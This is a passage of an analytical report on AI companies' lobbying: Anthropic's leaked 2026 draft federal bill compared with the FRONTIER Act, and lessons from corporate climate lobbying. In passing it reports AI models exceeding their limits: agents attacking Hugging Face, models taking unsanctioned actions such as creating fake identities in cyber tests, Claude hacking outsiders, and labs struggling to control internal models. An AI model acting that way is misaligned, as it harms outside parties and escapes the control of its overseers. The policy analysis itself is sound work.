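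The division is less sharp at Anthropic. Jack Clark, its policy head in 2025, co-founded the company and writes about AI risk. Below him, government affairs specialists do much of the policy work. Hank Dempsey led state policy during the fight over SB 1047, and Anthony Cimino leads federal affairs.

Google DeepMind has no separate voice in most legislative fights, because it belongs to Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had rejected DeepMind's long effort to gain more independence. In 2025 Kent Walker, a lawyer, oversaw both Google's public policy and its legal affairs. Demis Hassabis can publish a plan for testing AI under his own name, but when Google writes to legislators it also has to consider its search, advertising and cloud businesses. Hassabis signed the statement on extinction in 2023, and a year later Google opposed SB 1047 unless legislators amended it.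 Outsiders can't tell whether DeepMind argued for the bill inside Google and lost, or never wanted it.

### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

The draft federal bill that leaked from Anthropic in October 2026 is the best-documented case for testing this explanation. In June the company had asked Congress not to block state AI rules without a "rigorous" federal law, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Some congressional offices then wanted to know what its proposals would look like as a bill, so Anthropic's staff wrote one and gave it to a few of them. Politico published the draft on 16 October, and Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating it, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

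Critics compared it with the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan House bill from July. The Foundation for American Innovation traces that bill to the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that had drawn heavy criticism for overriding state laws. The table shows the main differences.

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Danger that justifies blocking a model | Imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people | Nearly identical |
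| Who decides | A federal court, after the Commerce Department files a petition | The Secretary of Commerce, subject to a hearing and court review afterwards |
| When the block begins | When the court orders it | When the company receives the Secretary's order |
| Outside evaluators | Register with Commerce and certify themselves | Need a licence from Commerce |
| Later changes to standards | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or for safe models | Commerce sets minimum requirements and reviews them every year |
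| State laws | Overrides laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports, and stops states from suspending models over catastrophic risk | Overrides laws on the same three subjects |

The thresholds are the least distinctive part of Anthropic's draft, since they come from California law. Both bills also cover only certain kinds of danger, mainly help with weapons, cyberattacks and escape from human control. Neither would clearly have covered the July attack on Hugging Face, unless officials could show that it pointed to something far worse.

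The role of the courts is a much bigger difference. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, separate from an evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. It would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

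A judge would presumably consider that harm anyway, because it is the reason for the petition. But the instruction could still matter in a close case. At Anthropic's revenue of about $5.6 billion a month, an order that stopped all its sales for two weeks would cost it roughly $2.6 billion, more than the $1 billion in damage that the draft counts as catastrophic. An order against one model would cost less, but a court that weighed only money might still refuse to block a model whose expected damage was just above the threshold.

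The FRONTIER Act protects companies too. Representative Trahan's office says a developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent. After the hearing, the developer could appeal to the federal courts in Washington. Most of these protections would apply while the model was already off the market, whereas under Anthropic's draft the public would bear the risk during the dispute.

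Evaluators matter in both bills because they would see far more of a company's work than Commerce would. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic's draft would let a developer pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require an evaluator to show that it was independent of the AI industry and to get its methods approved. The evaluator would lose its licence if those methods became obsolete. It would also lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the failure and recommended a remedy that the developer did not carry out. Commerce could also order an extra assessment at any time.

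The FRONTIER Act also has weaknesses. It would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits over a catastrophe except for willful misconduct, which would remove one reason for them to be careful. It would also let officials raise the computing threshold for frontier models but not lower it, so a dangerous model trained below the threshold could remain outside the law. Hashim credits Anthropic's draft with better provisions on company security and with ways of handling containment failures and automated AI research, but he still considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

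### The objections and Cimino's reply

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". This objection is persuasive because a company chooses its own auditor, and an undemanding one saves it time and money. Licensing does not remove that incentive, but a licensed auditor can lose its licence if its audits are too lax.

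Other critics focused on the combined effect of preemption and Commerce's lack of power to set standards. If federal law overrode the state rules and Commerce could not tighten the federal ones, only Congress could respond to a new danger. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, told Hashim that anyone who overrides state safety laws should at least create federal regulation "that can evolve in time". Hashim found the rigidity indefensible for a company whose co-founder Jack Clark thought AI might fully improve itself within a year. Calvin argued that because the bill would stop state courts from suspending a frontier model, it would probably make it harder for a court to restrict one than under existing law.

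Cimino had at most four days to write his reply, which Mowshowitz reproduces at length, and he defended some clauses more firmly than others. He wrote that preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like", and promised to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut a model down. His political reason for including preemption was that some members of Congress would not pass a safety law that left both state and federal regulation unconstrained. He thought it was probably time to reconsider the threshold numbers.

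Cimino still supported the court requirement. He explained that Anthropic wanted Commerce to be able to ask a court to block a model, as the government can with urgent workplace or chemical hazards. Mowshowitz replied that even workplace safety law lets the government get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He also thought that ordinary industrial hazards were a poor model because mistakes with frontier AI could be irreversible. Cimino did accept that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power.

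### Amodei's statement that he had not read the draft

In early December, Bullock wrote that Anthropic's leaders had always said sensible things about legislation but now had to be judged by their actions. Amodei answered with a post of more than 2,200 words. According to 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), he wrote that he had not read the leaked text himself because it was not a serious attempt to pass a bill. He said that for a real attempt, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington talking to members of Congress.

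He took responsibility for his team packaging the language as something that looked like a complete bill, which he called a mistake, and for a preemption clause that was too broad. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he thought the team had gone beyond its intended task. He denied that Anthropic had abandoned stricter regulation. He wrote that federal law should mainly be a minimum that states could exceed, according to 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026).

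His account of SB 1047 was very different. He recalled that he had written several possible structures for the bill, discussed them with its sponsors, developed one with Anthropic's lawyers and written most of the company's letter requesting amendments. Dempsey had signed that letter, so a signature from the policy team does not show that the policy team made the decision. Because he was so involved, delegation also cannot explain why Anthropic asked California to drop most penalties that would apply before harm occurred.

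### Delegation, self-interest or distrust

Amodei's statement is good evidence that delegation went wrong on preemption. A specialist who turned the company's June principle into clauses could easily have written them too broadly. Cimino's quick promise to revise them supports this reading.

This explanation accounts for less of the rest of the draft. In October an Anthropic spokesperson said the text contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's description of a minor exercise in translation. Cimino had presented the court requirement as Anthropic's aim, and Amodei did not name it as a mistake in December. Even if the text began as a drafting accident, Anthropic made it company policy by defending it after the criticism, regardless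 of who wrote the first version.

Hashim thinks the draft shows business interests prevailing over safety concerns. Self-certified evaluators would be cheaper and less intrusive, a slow blocking procedure would protect sales, and a ban on suspensions by states would remove another threat. Anthropic was also about a month from selling shares to the public. But a company that wanted only weak rules would have had little reason to add provisions on security and automated research that the FRONTIER Act lacked. The self-interest explanation is most convincing for the evaluator clause, which Cimino's reply and Amodei's post, as reported, did little to defend.

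Distrust of the executive branch is the best explanation for the court. Days after Anthropic asked for a blocking power in June, the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off foreign users of two models, and Anthropic complied by shutting them off for every customer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026) reports that Amodei called the government's concern vague and the result of a misunderstanding, but still maintained that the government should be able to restrict dangerous technology. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) noted that nobody had settled who should make such a decision or what evidence should justify it. One answer to who should decide is a judge who does not have to defer to the Commerce Department.

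The order of events supports this. Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March and still asked for a government blocking power in June, so a dispute over military contracts had not deterred it. The court requirement appeared in the draft that followed the June order. However, Cimino also said that the draft would not replace the government's export controls or other national security powers. The Miami Herald describes the June order as an export letter, so the draft might not have prevented another order like the one that made Anthropic distrustful. Distrust of the Trump administration also doesn't explain why states should lose the power to suspend a model.

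Sincere distrust of the government is also hard to separate from self-interest here, because the government had acted against Anthropic. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, concluded that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it feared a government too weak to enforce rules on everyone. A company could sincerely fear such enforcement and still propose a law that left the public less safe.

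### Employees who doubt their own models

Research staff grew more worried during the same months. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, a source told Axios that the incident had started a broader change in how the labs thought about scaling safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. In September, Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align such systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", according to Fortune (2026).

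On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies had stopped believing that their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and the companies had struggled to control them in internal tests. Some employees expected to solve the problem, while others wanted training to stop. They were also debating whether the companies should use future frontier models only internally. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back.

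If these accounts are right, the clauses on internal use are among the most important in any bill, because the most dangerous models may never reach a customer. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had told Axios in June that people could misuse unreleased models inside a company or leak them to adversaries. She suggested assessing each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every three months. The blocking powers in the FRONTIER Act and in Amodei's November principles both extend to internal use.

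The November accounts do not show how many employees hold these doubts, or that the companies' lobbyists disagree with them. Senior figures at several companies had also signed the employees' statement on pacing, so any decoupling at these companies exists even though some leaders share the researchers' fears.

### What leaders still decide

Leaders choose whom to hire, what to delegate and which associations to fund. A chief executive who puts a political strategist in charge of policy knows roughly what work to expect. If an association opposes a bill that the company privately favours, as happens in other industries too, the company can object publicly or stop paying its dues. Leaders may be surprised by a single bad clause, but they can hardly be surprised by a position that lasts for years.

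Chief executives also made several of the most important statements themselves. Sam Altman testified against prior approval in the Senate in 2025, and Amodei telephoned the governor about SB 1047. Decoupling explains Google's record better, because Hassabis, who signed the warning, runs only one part of the company, though Google's top management could have adopted his view.

Amodei's choice not to read the draft also reflected his priorities. Text that a leading developer gives Congress can end up in a law whether or not its chief executive considers it a serious proposal. In December Amodei announced that he would personally take part in state and federal lobbying over the coming months. If Anthropic then supports a bill with licensed evaluators and a faster way to block a model, delegation will look like a major cause of what went wrong in October. Amodei will no longer be able to attribute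 the request for a slow court procedure to his staff if the company keeps making it.

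## What corporate climate lobbying shows

Before AI companies warned of a danger and opposed laws against it, many companies had done the same on climate change. Researchers have measured corporate climate lobbying far more thoroughly than AI lobbying.

### How InfluenceMap scores lobbying

The most widely used scores come from InfluenceMap, a nonprofit think tank that rates more than 1,000 companies and about 350 industry associations. InfluenceMap's *LobbyMap Methodology* describes the process, which works roughly like this:

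1. Analysts collect public evidence, such as responses to government consultations, chief executives' statements, company websites, financial filings and press reports.
2. They choose a benchmark. If a government body responsible for carrying out the Paris climate agreement has proposed a specific policy, they normally compare the company's position with that proposal. Otherwise they use the findings of the IPCC, the UN's climate science body, on how to limit warming to about 1.5°C.
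3. They score each piece of evidence from −2 (opposes the policy) to +2 (strongly supports it or wants it strengthened). Support with major conditions that would weaken the policy gets −1.
4. They combine these scores into one number from 0 to 100. Submissions to regulators and statements by top managers count most, and recent evidence counts more than old evidence.
5. They score trade associations in the same way, then weight each one by its power and by how close the company is to it.
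6. They merge the company's own score with that of its associations into a grade from A+ to F. A total above 75 means broad support for policies that fit the Paris agreement, and one below 50 means misalignment.

The weights can change a company's classification. Suppose a company's website earns +2 and its response to a consultation earns −1. The simple average is 0.5, or about 63 if the scale converts evenly to 0–100, so the company seems to have a mixed record. If the consultation response counts three times as much as the website, the average falls to −0.25, or about 44, and the company is misaligned.

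InfluenceMap cannot see private meetings and does not estimate whether a company's lobbying changed a law. It describes its method as policy neutral because governments and the IPCC supply the benchmarks. But a company that wants a weaker version of a proposal loses points even if it believes the weaker version would work better.

### Lobbying compared with pledges

InfluenceMap's *Net Zero Greenwash* (2023) also compares the lobbying of almost 300 large companies with their own promises. Of these companies, 87 percent had a net zero emissions target or something similar. The report put 21.5 percent of all the companies at significant risk of "net zero greenwash" because they had such a target and a lobbying grade of D or lower. This group included ExxonMobil, Chevron and Delta Air Lines. Another 36.5 percent had a target and a grade between C and D+.

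InfluenceMap's headline figure of 58 percent combines these two groups. The smaller figure is a better measure of outright contradiction, because companies with middling grades support some climate policies. It is still rough, because companies with modest and ambitious targets count the same.

InfluenceMap also counted the pages on each company's website that used terms such as "net zero". The correlation between this count and the company's lobbying score was only 0.11. The count therefore accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in the scores, which makes it almost useless for predicting how a company will lobby on climate.

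More recent figures are better, at least in Europe. Among nearly 200 companies in InfluenceMap's *European Industry and the EU's Climate Policy 2024–29* (2025), the misaligned share fell from 34 percent in 2019 to 13 percent in 2025, and the fully aligned share rose from 3 to 23 percent. Worldwide, 15 percent of the companies InfluenceMap tracks had aligned their lobbying by 2024, up from 2 percent in 2020, according to SDG Action's *Net-zero saboteurs*. Europe's figures improved while the EU was adopting a large package of climate laws. Some companies may have come to support these laws because they had already invested in complying with them.

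### Lobbying, emissions and share returns

Leippold, Sautner and Yu (2024), in *Corporate Climate Lobbying*, estimated how much American listed companies spent on lobbying the federal government about climate. Their May 2026 update uses 288,596 lobbying reports filed between 2001 and 2025. About a tenth of the reports mentioned a climate bill or a term such as "carbon emission". Because companies report only their total spending, Leippold and colleagues divided each total equally among the issues in the report.

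Leippold and colleagues then had to work out which side each company was on. A language model that read the descriptions of climate issues found no clear position in more than 76 percent of the climate reports, so they looked at political donations. They counted a company's climate lobbying as opposed to climate action if its executives had given at least 75 percent of their donations over three years to Republicans, and as supportive if the money had gone to Democrats. When executives' donations did not settle the matter, they used those of the company's lobbyists. The method is crude, but its results broadly agreed with InfluenceMap's grades and with companies' own answers to an investor survey.

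Companies that lobbied on climate spent an average of $267,000 a year against climate action and $195,000 for it. Companies with more carbon-intensive businesses spent more on opposition relative to their assets. An increase of one standard deviation in carbon intensity was associated with an increase in this spending equal to 42 percent of its average. Among electricity producers, those that relied on coal and gas lobbied more against climate action, and those that relied on nuclear power lobbied more for it. Self-interest does not explain everything, though, because producers that relied on renewable energy did not spend more on supportive lobbying.

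Since 2010, an increase of one standard deviation in a company's lobbying against climate laws has been associated with share returns about 3 percent a year higher. Leippold and colleagues argue that this lobbying indicates which companies would lose most from strict climate laws. Investors pay less for such risky shares, which raises their expected return. Consistent with this, share prices fell when companies disclosed such lobbying, and these companies' shares also fell around the announcement of the Inflation Reduction Act, a major American climate law. Their profits did not exceed expectations, as they might have if successful lobbying explained the higher returns.

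Delmas, Lim and Nairn-Birch (2015), in *Corporate Environmental Performance and Lobbying*, proposed that lobbying has a U-shaped relationship with emissions, with the cleanest and dirtiest companies spending the most. Leippold and colleagues report that the published version of the study confirmed this pattern. Total spending on climate lobbying largely hides the split between these two groups, and AI lobbying totals also hide the split between the two sides.

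Climate lobbying also seems to have affected what became law. Leippold and colleagues cite an estimate by Meng and Rode that lobbying reduced the chance of passing a major American climate bill, which failed in 2010, by 13 percentage points. Meng and Rode put the social cost at $60 billion.

### What ExxonMobil knew

The best evidence that a company knew more than it admitted concerns ExxonMobil. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examined 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's scientists. Twelve of these contained 16 projections of future temperatures, dating from 1977 to 2003. Supran and colleagues counted a projection as accurate if it matched the warming that followed to within the margin of statistical uncertainty.

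By this standard, 63 to 83 percent of the projections were accurate. On average, they predicted 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade, which matched the projections of independent scientists. A vague projection can pass such a test easily, so Supran and colleagues also gave each one a skill score, which measures how much better it did than an assumption of no warming. According to the Potsdam Institute's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), the projections that ExxonMobil's scientists modelled themselves had an average skill score of 72 percent. The projections that NASA's James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent.

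In public, the company exaggerated the uncertainties, criticised climate models and encouraged talk of global cooling, which its own scientists had rejected. A 1982 briefing that contained one of the projections circulated widely among Exxon's management. Supran and Oreskes have advised on some of the lawsuits against oil companies, so they are not neutral, but the documents are in public archives and other researchers can repeat the calculations.

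### How trade associations separate promises from lobbying

ExxonMobil long disputed the danger of climate change, while the French oil company TotalEnergies publicly supports action on methane, which warms the planet more than 80 times as strongly as carbon dioxide over 20 years. In 2021 TotalEnergies promised to support policies to reduce methane emissions, including through its trade associations. But Marchand and Jordan (2026), in *French Oil Giant Backs Dozens of Lobby Groups Fighting New Methane Rules*, found that the company belonged to at least 32 associations that had worked against methane rules in the previous two years.

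At least 25 of the associations had backed delaying or weakening an EU regulation requiring oil and gas importers to meet standards on leaks. The rules were due to take effect in January 2027, but in October 2026 EU ministers recommended a one-year delay, and the European Parliament wanted three years. The Trump administration had also pressed for changes, so the associations may not be solely responsible.

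TotalEnergies says it supports the regulation but wants more clarity for importers and a balance with energy security. It did not answer questions about its associations' work on the regulation. Marchand and Jordan saw emails showing that in May a TotalEnergies executive had discussed ways to delay and amend the regulation with members of one of these associations, which is stronger evidence than membership alone.

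Companies with much less to lose from climate policy also stay in trade associations that oppose it. The Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership's *How can companies use their lobbying to drive a net zero future?* names Google, Toyota and Intel, which have strong climate commitments, as members of trade groups that resisted European climate policy. It explains that companies concentrate their lobbying on the few issues that affect their survival, which include climate policy for fossil fuel companies but not for most others.

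Suppose an association has 20 members, and a climate law would cost two of them $50 million each and earn the other 18 $8 million each. The members would have a net gain of $44 million. But the two losers will send people to every meeting, while the other 18 are busy with matters worth more than $8 million to them, so the association opposes the law. The 18 can keep supporting climate action in public and not lobby against it themselves, even though their association does. This separates a company's promises from its lobbying even more than an independent-minded government affairs team does.

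InfluenceMap's European figures fit this account. Only 12 percent of associations were fully aligned in 2025, about half the share among companies, and BusinessEurope, which represents business in general, had a grade of D−. Leippold and colleagues estimate that lobbying through associations adds about 13 percent to companies' direct spending against climate action, but only about 4 percent to their spending in favour of it. But a company that disagrees with its association can help build another. The Corporate Leaders Group, whose members include utilities and consumer goods companies, campaigned successfully for several of the EU's climate laws.

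### What investors got when they asked for disclosure

Some large investors have tried to close the gap by making companies report on their lobbying. ISS-Corporate's *Climate Lobbying* describes shareholder proposals for companies to report whether their lobbying fits the Paris agreement. In 2022 a group of investors published a standard with 14 tests of how a company supervises and discloses its climate lobbying.

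InfluenceMap's *Lobbying 'Blind Spot' Undermining Progress on Climate* looked at companies that the investor coalition Climate Action 100+ had singled out and found that 91 percent belonged to at least one major association whose lobbying conflicted with the Paris agreement. Only 24 companies had published a review of their memberships, and none of these reviews fully met investors' expectations.

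By 2025 more than 100 companies had published detailed reviews of their lobbying. But InfluenceMap's *Disclosure on Corporate Climate Policy Engagement* (2025), which checked the reports of 450 companies against their actual lobbying, found that most were inadequate. Nearly three quarters of the companies reported something about their own lobbying, but only 15 percent did so completely and accurately. Almost 90 percent said little or nothing useful about their trade associations, the lobbying channel that companies find most convenient.

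InfluenceMap gives investors much of the credit for the best reports. It works closely with them, so it has some interest in their success. Disclosure was also best in Europe, where the law had begun to cover climate lobbying, and InfluenceMap itself concluded that voluntary reporting was not enough.

A similar campaign would probably achieve less at AI companies. Founders control most of the votes at Alphabet and Meta, a separate trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, and OpenAI has no public shareholders yet. Microsoft would be an easier target because it has no controlling shareholder.

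### Why DuPont changed sides

A company can also drop its opposition when its interests change. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer, disputed the evidence and resisted limits, though it promised to stop making CFCs if science showed they were dangerous. In September 1986 it endorsed international limits. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them to halve CFC production. In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

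A treaty restricting CFCs had come to suit DuPont commercially. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and further American rules would have hurt DuPont but not its European competitors, whereas a treaty would bind them all. DuPont could also develop substitutes, but these cost more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them unless the law restricted CFCs, as a treaty would. DuPont could afford the change because CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue.

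The science had also advanced. British researchers reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and DuPont announced its exit from CFCs days after a scientific panel found ozone losses over the northern hemisphere. That timing fits its old promise. But DuPont had endorsed international limits in 1986, before measurements over Antarctica firmly linked the hole to CFCs, which suggests that commercial interests mattered at least as much at that stage.

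Like DuPont, AI companies have asked for rules that bind their competitors, but unlike DuPont, they have no substitute to sell. Frontier models are most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's business, while CFCs were 2 percent of DuPont's. The closest equivalent would be a reliable way to control very capable models. A company that had one before its rivals would have a commercial reason to want the law to require it.

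### How far the comparison with AI holds

An important difference between ExxonMobil and the AI companies is that ExxonMobil hid a danger its scientists understood, whereas AI executives announce the danger themselves. Companies like TotalEnergies, which accept the problem and help fund opposition to the remedy, are a closer match. But a company can issue general warnings and still play down its own incidents, as Anthropic did when it first told Congress that Claude's hacking of outsiders was best understood as a result of misconfiguration.

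Climate laws also threaten the product more directly. An oil company that obeys a strict climate law will usually sell less oil, while an AI company that followed SB 1047 could have sold almost everything it had planned to, except a model too dangerous to release. If the companies with the most to lose lobby hardest, as Leippold and colleagues found for climate, AI companies should resist limits on the pace of development much more than they resisted safety protocols. Their support for pacing in 2026 seems to contradict this, but no legislature has yet come close to making them slow down.

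Climate damage grows over decades, while an AI catastrophe could be sudden and irreversible. A climate law that arrives five years late can still prevent most of the damage, and voters can check the forecasts against each year's temperatures. Delaying AI rules could therefore do more harm, but until a catastrophe happened, nobody could show that the delay had done any. AI executives who expect the danger within a few years also have a personal reason to want effective rules, because they and their families would be among the victims, whereas an oil executive in 1980 could expect to die before the worst of the warming.

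The biggest obstacle to applying InfluenceMap's method to AI is the lack of an agreed policy goal to use as a benchmark. On climate, governments have agreed on a temperature goal, and the IPCC assesses which policies could meet it. An analyst could use SB 1047 itself as the benchmark for AI and give OpenAI's letter opposing the bill −2. Anthropic's letter of July 2024 would get −1, because it offered support only if legislators softened the bill. But some of the changes Anthropic wanted may have improved the bill, and analysts have no accepted way to tell.

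### Methods that would work for AI now

A company's own proposals could serve as the missing benchmark. Analysts would take a company's latest published proposal, record its date, and score each letter, amendment and draft bill from −2 to +2 by how well it matched the proposal. Anthropic's leaked draft might get −1 against its June 2026 proposal, because the draft made the blocking power depend on a court. Readers could check each document's score, whereas existing AI scorecards mostly summarise a company's record in a few sentences.

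But a company could earn top marks by proposing very little. A second score should therefore rate the proposal itself by whether it would stop the release in a fixed case, such as the model that fails its virus test.

Analysts could grade AI trade associations now, since many of their letters are public. InfluenceMap gives an association's lobbying more weight in a company's score when the two are closely tied. By that method, Tech:NYC's letter against the RAISE Act would count more against Meta, which co-founded the group, than against an ordinary member.

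Share prices offer another test. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, all have listed shares, so researchers could see how prices move when a bill like the FRONTIER Act advances or stalls. Five companies are too few for firm conclusions, and most of them earn much of their money from other products, so Anthropic's shares would be the most informative.

A company's position on climate can be inferred from its donations to the two parties because Democrats and Republicans in Congress vote in almost opposite ways on the issue. This method would fail for AI, on which the parties are less divided. The Senate rejected preemption of state AI laws by 99 votes to 1, and the FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties. Donations to the rival AI super PACs are a better guide, though Greg Brockman's donations show that an executive may support a group whose aims differ from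 the company's.

The ExxonMobil study is the hardest to repeat because it depends on internal documents, which journalists found only in 2015, 38 years after the earliest projection. Outsiders can already do part of this work by checking companies' dated forecasts, such as Amodei's 2024 estimate of when serious misuse might begin. Comparing internal test results with public statements requires access to the results, but the FRONTIER Act's licensed evaluators could make that comparison while the models were still in use.

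## Differences between companies as a test of the explanations

Comparing AI companies can test the explanations, even though only about six American companies matter at the frontier, far fewer than the hundreds that climate researchers can compare. Each explanation traces opposition to something that some companies have more of than others. If investors are the cause, for example, the companies that depend most on outside money should oppose binding rules most strongly.

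### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Companies that should resist most | Rules they should resist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap talk | All companies that warn, however loudly | Any rule that costs them something |
| Competition | Companies in a close race | Rules that leave out a serious rival |
| Disagreement over design | No pattern by wealth or market position | Badly drafted bills, but not improved versions |
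| The case for waiting | Companies that have seen the least evidence of danger | Detailed rules, until the evidence is strong |
| Investor pressure | Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI before its merger with SpaceX | Rules that delay releases |
| Political opportunism | Companies that want the most from the current government | Whatever that government dislikes |
| Motivated reasoning | Leading companies that consider themselves careful | Rules that could cost them their lead |
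| Divided organisations | Google and Microsoft, where the people who signed warnings do not run the company | Rules that affect the rest of the business |
| Ordinary commercial interest | Companies whose products the rule would hurt, whatever they believe | Rules that hurt those products |

Ordinary commercial interest is a baseline for comparison. It explains why companies oppose rules in any industry, with or without a warning.

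The companies differ in six ways that are relevant to these predictions. One is whether they let anyone download their model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model.

| Feature | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | Meta | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warnings | Strongest | Strong | Strong from Hassabis, weaker from Google | Moderate | Mild | Strong from Musk |
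| Leaders' earlier views | Amodei worried by 2013 | Altman worried in the 2010s | DeepMind's founders worried early | Its founders no longer run it | No similar record | Musk has long wanted AI regulation |
| Ownership and funding | A trust elects most directors, founders hold 50.1 percent of ordinary votes; outside capital | Foundation controls it; outside capital | Founders hold most votes; own profits | No controlling owner; own profits | Zuckerberg holds most votes; own profits | Musk controls it; outside capital, now SpaceX |
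| Other business | Almost none | Little | Search, advertising, cloud | Software, cloud | Social media, advertising | Rockets, satellites, social media |
| Open weights | None | Some smaller models | Smaller models | Smaller models | Its main models until recently | Some older models |
| Position in late 2026 | At the front | At the front | Close to the front | Has relied on OpenAI's models | Close again after falling behind | Behind the leaders |

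This comparison counts against investor pressure as an explanation. Google, Microsoft and Meta can pay for much of their AI work themselves, yet in 2025 they sided with OpenAI on preemption.

The divided-organisations explanation fits better, at least for Google. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed that frontier models should eventually have to pass tests to enter the American market. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's policy paper as softer. Google proposes a body that the industry would fund and the government would supervise. Developers would certify to this body that a much more capable model was ready for release, and the government would get no general power to block the release. Audit firms would at first check mainly whether a company had followed its own procedures. The two plans overlap, since Hassabis also wanted to begin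 with voluntary testing, but Google's plan leaves more decisions to the developer.

A company's other business can also predict its position on a particular rule. In January 2025 the Biden administration limited exports of AI chips according to the buyer's country. *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) compared the companies' responses. Google and Microsoft both rent out computing power. Google complained of "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers", and Microsoft wanted more countries in the group that could import without limits. Anthropic, which has no cloud business, wanted tighter limits on many countries. But OpenAI, which had no large cloud business either, agreed with Microsoft.

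Microsoft is the hardest company to classify. In 2023, the year Altman asked the Senate for licences, Microsoft proposed a regulator that would license both powerful models and the data centers that train them. This is one of the strictest requests from any of the six, though a company that owns many data centers might expect to get a licence more easily than a newcomer. Pielemeier and colleagues still had to use that proposal for their comparison in November 2026, although it predates the fights over SB 1047 and preemption and so is a poor guide to what Microsoft wants now.

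### Meta opposes rules but warns less

Meta lobbied against SB 1047, supported preemption and refused to sign the European code of practice. It also has the mildest view of the danger. In his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence brings serious challenges, but he was surprised that the industry's talk was "so filled with doom". He did not understand why people who expected AI to make most of humanity irrelevant "would rush to build that future". He thought the best protection was to give everyone access to powerful AI, so that people and institutions with competing interests would keep each other in check.

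This view leads him to reject government review before release. He argues that the United States could lose its lead if releases were delayed by even a month. Instead, he offers to give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. Pielemeier and colleagues found no mention of outside audits in his essay. In September, after several rivals had called for a coordinated slowdown, he replied that every laboratory already had the "responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely and faced "significant liability" if they caused harm, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026).

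Meta therefore has little or no gap between belief and policy. A company that thinks the danger is manageable and expects a rule to hurt its business has an obvious reason to oppose it. This strengthens the baseline explanation. It also weakens any theory that treats opposition as a sign of hidden insincerity, since OpenAI and Google opposed much the same rules in 2024 and 2025, perhaps for the same commercial reasons. Their strong warnings remain puzzling mainly because they seem to have made so little difference. Both companies did sign the European code, so the warnings may have had some effect.

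Open weights could also explain Meta's record. They gave Meta a plausible reason to oppose liability under SB 1047, but they explain less of its position in 2026. *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) reports that Meta still advocates open models but has changed course over the past year or so, after its Llama models disappointed. Meta did not become friendlier to review before release, as it should have if open weights had been the main obstacle.

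Meta's market position may matter too. The company had fallen behind and was spending billions of dollars to catch up, so a limit on pace could have kept it behind. *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) reports that the Muse Wonder model returned Meta to the top group in October, a month after Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. If he now becomes more open to a shared limit on pace, Meta's competitive position will look like a better explanation for that rejection than his beliefs.

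Meta's interests may also have shaped Zuckerberg's beliefs. Yank-Jacobs thinks the essay can be read either as cover for the business or as an expression of sincere but confused values, and points out that Meta is one of five companies that together own two thirds of the world's computing power for AI. Motivated reasoning predicts that people who profit from a technology will consider it safe, which describes Zuckerberg better than Amodei. Zuckerberg's argument about liability is especially convenient for Meta, which complained in 2024 that SB 1047 would make developers liable for what other people did with their models. He later cited liability as a reason the industry didn't need a coordinated slowdown.

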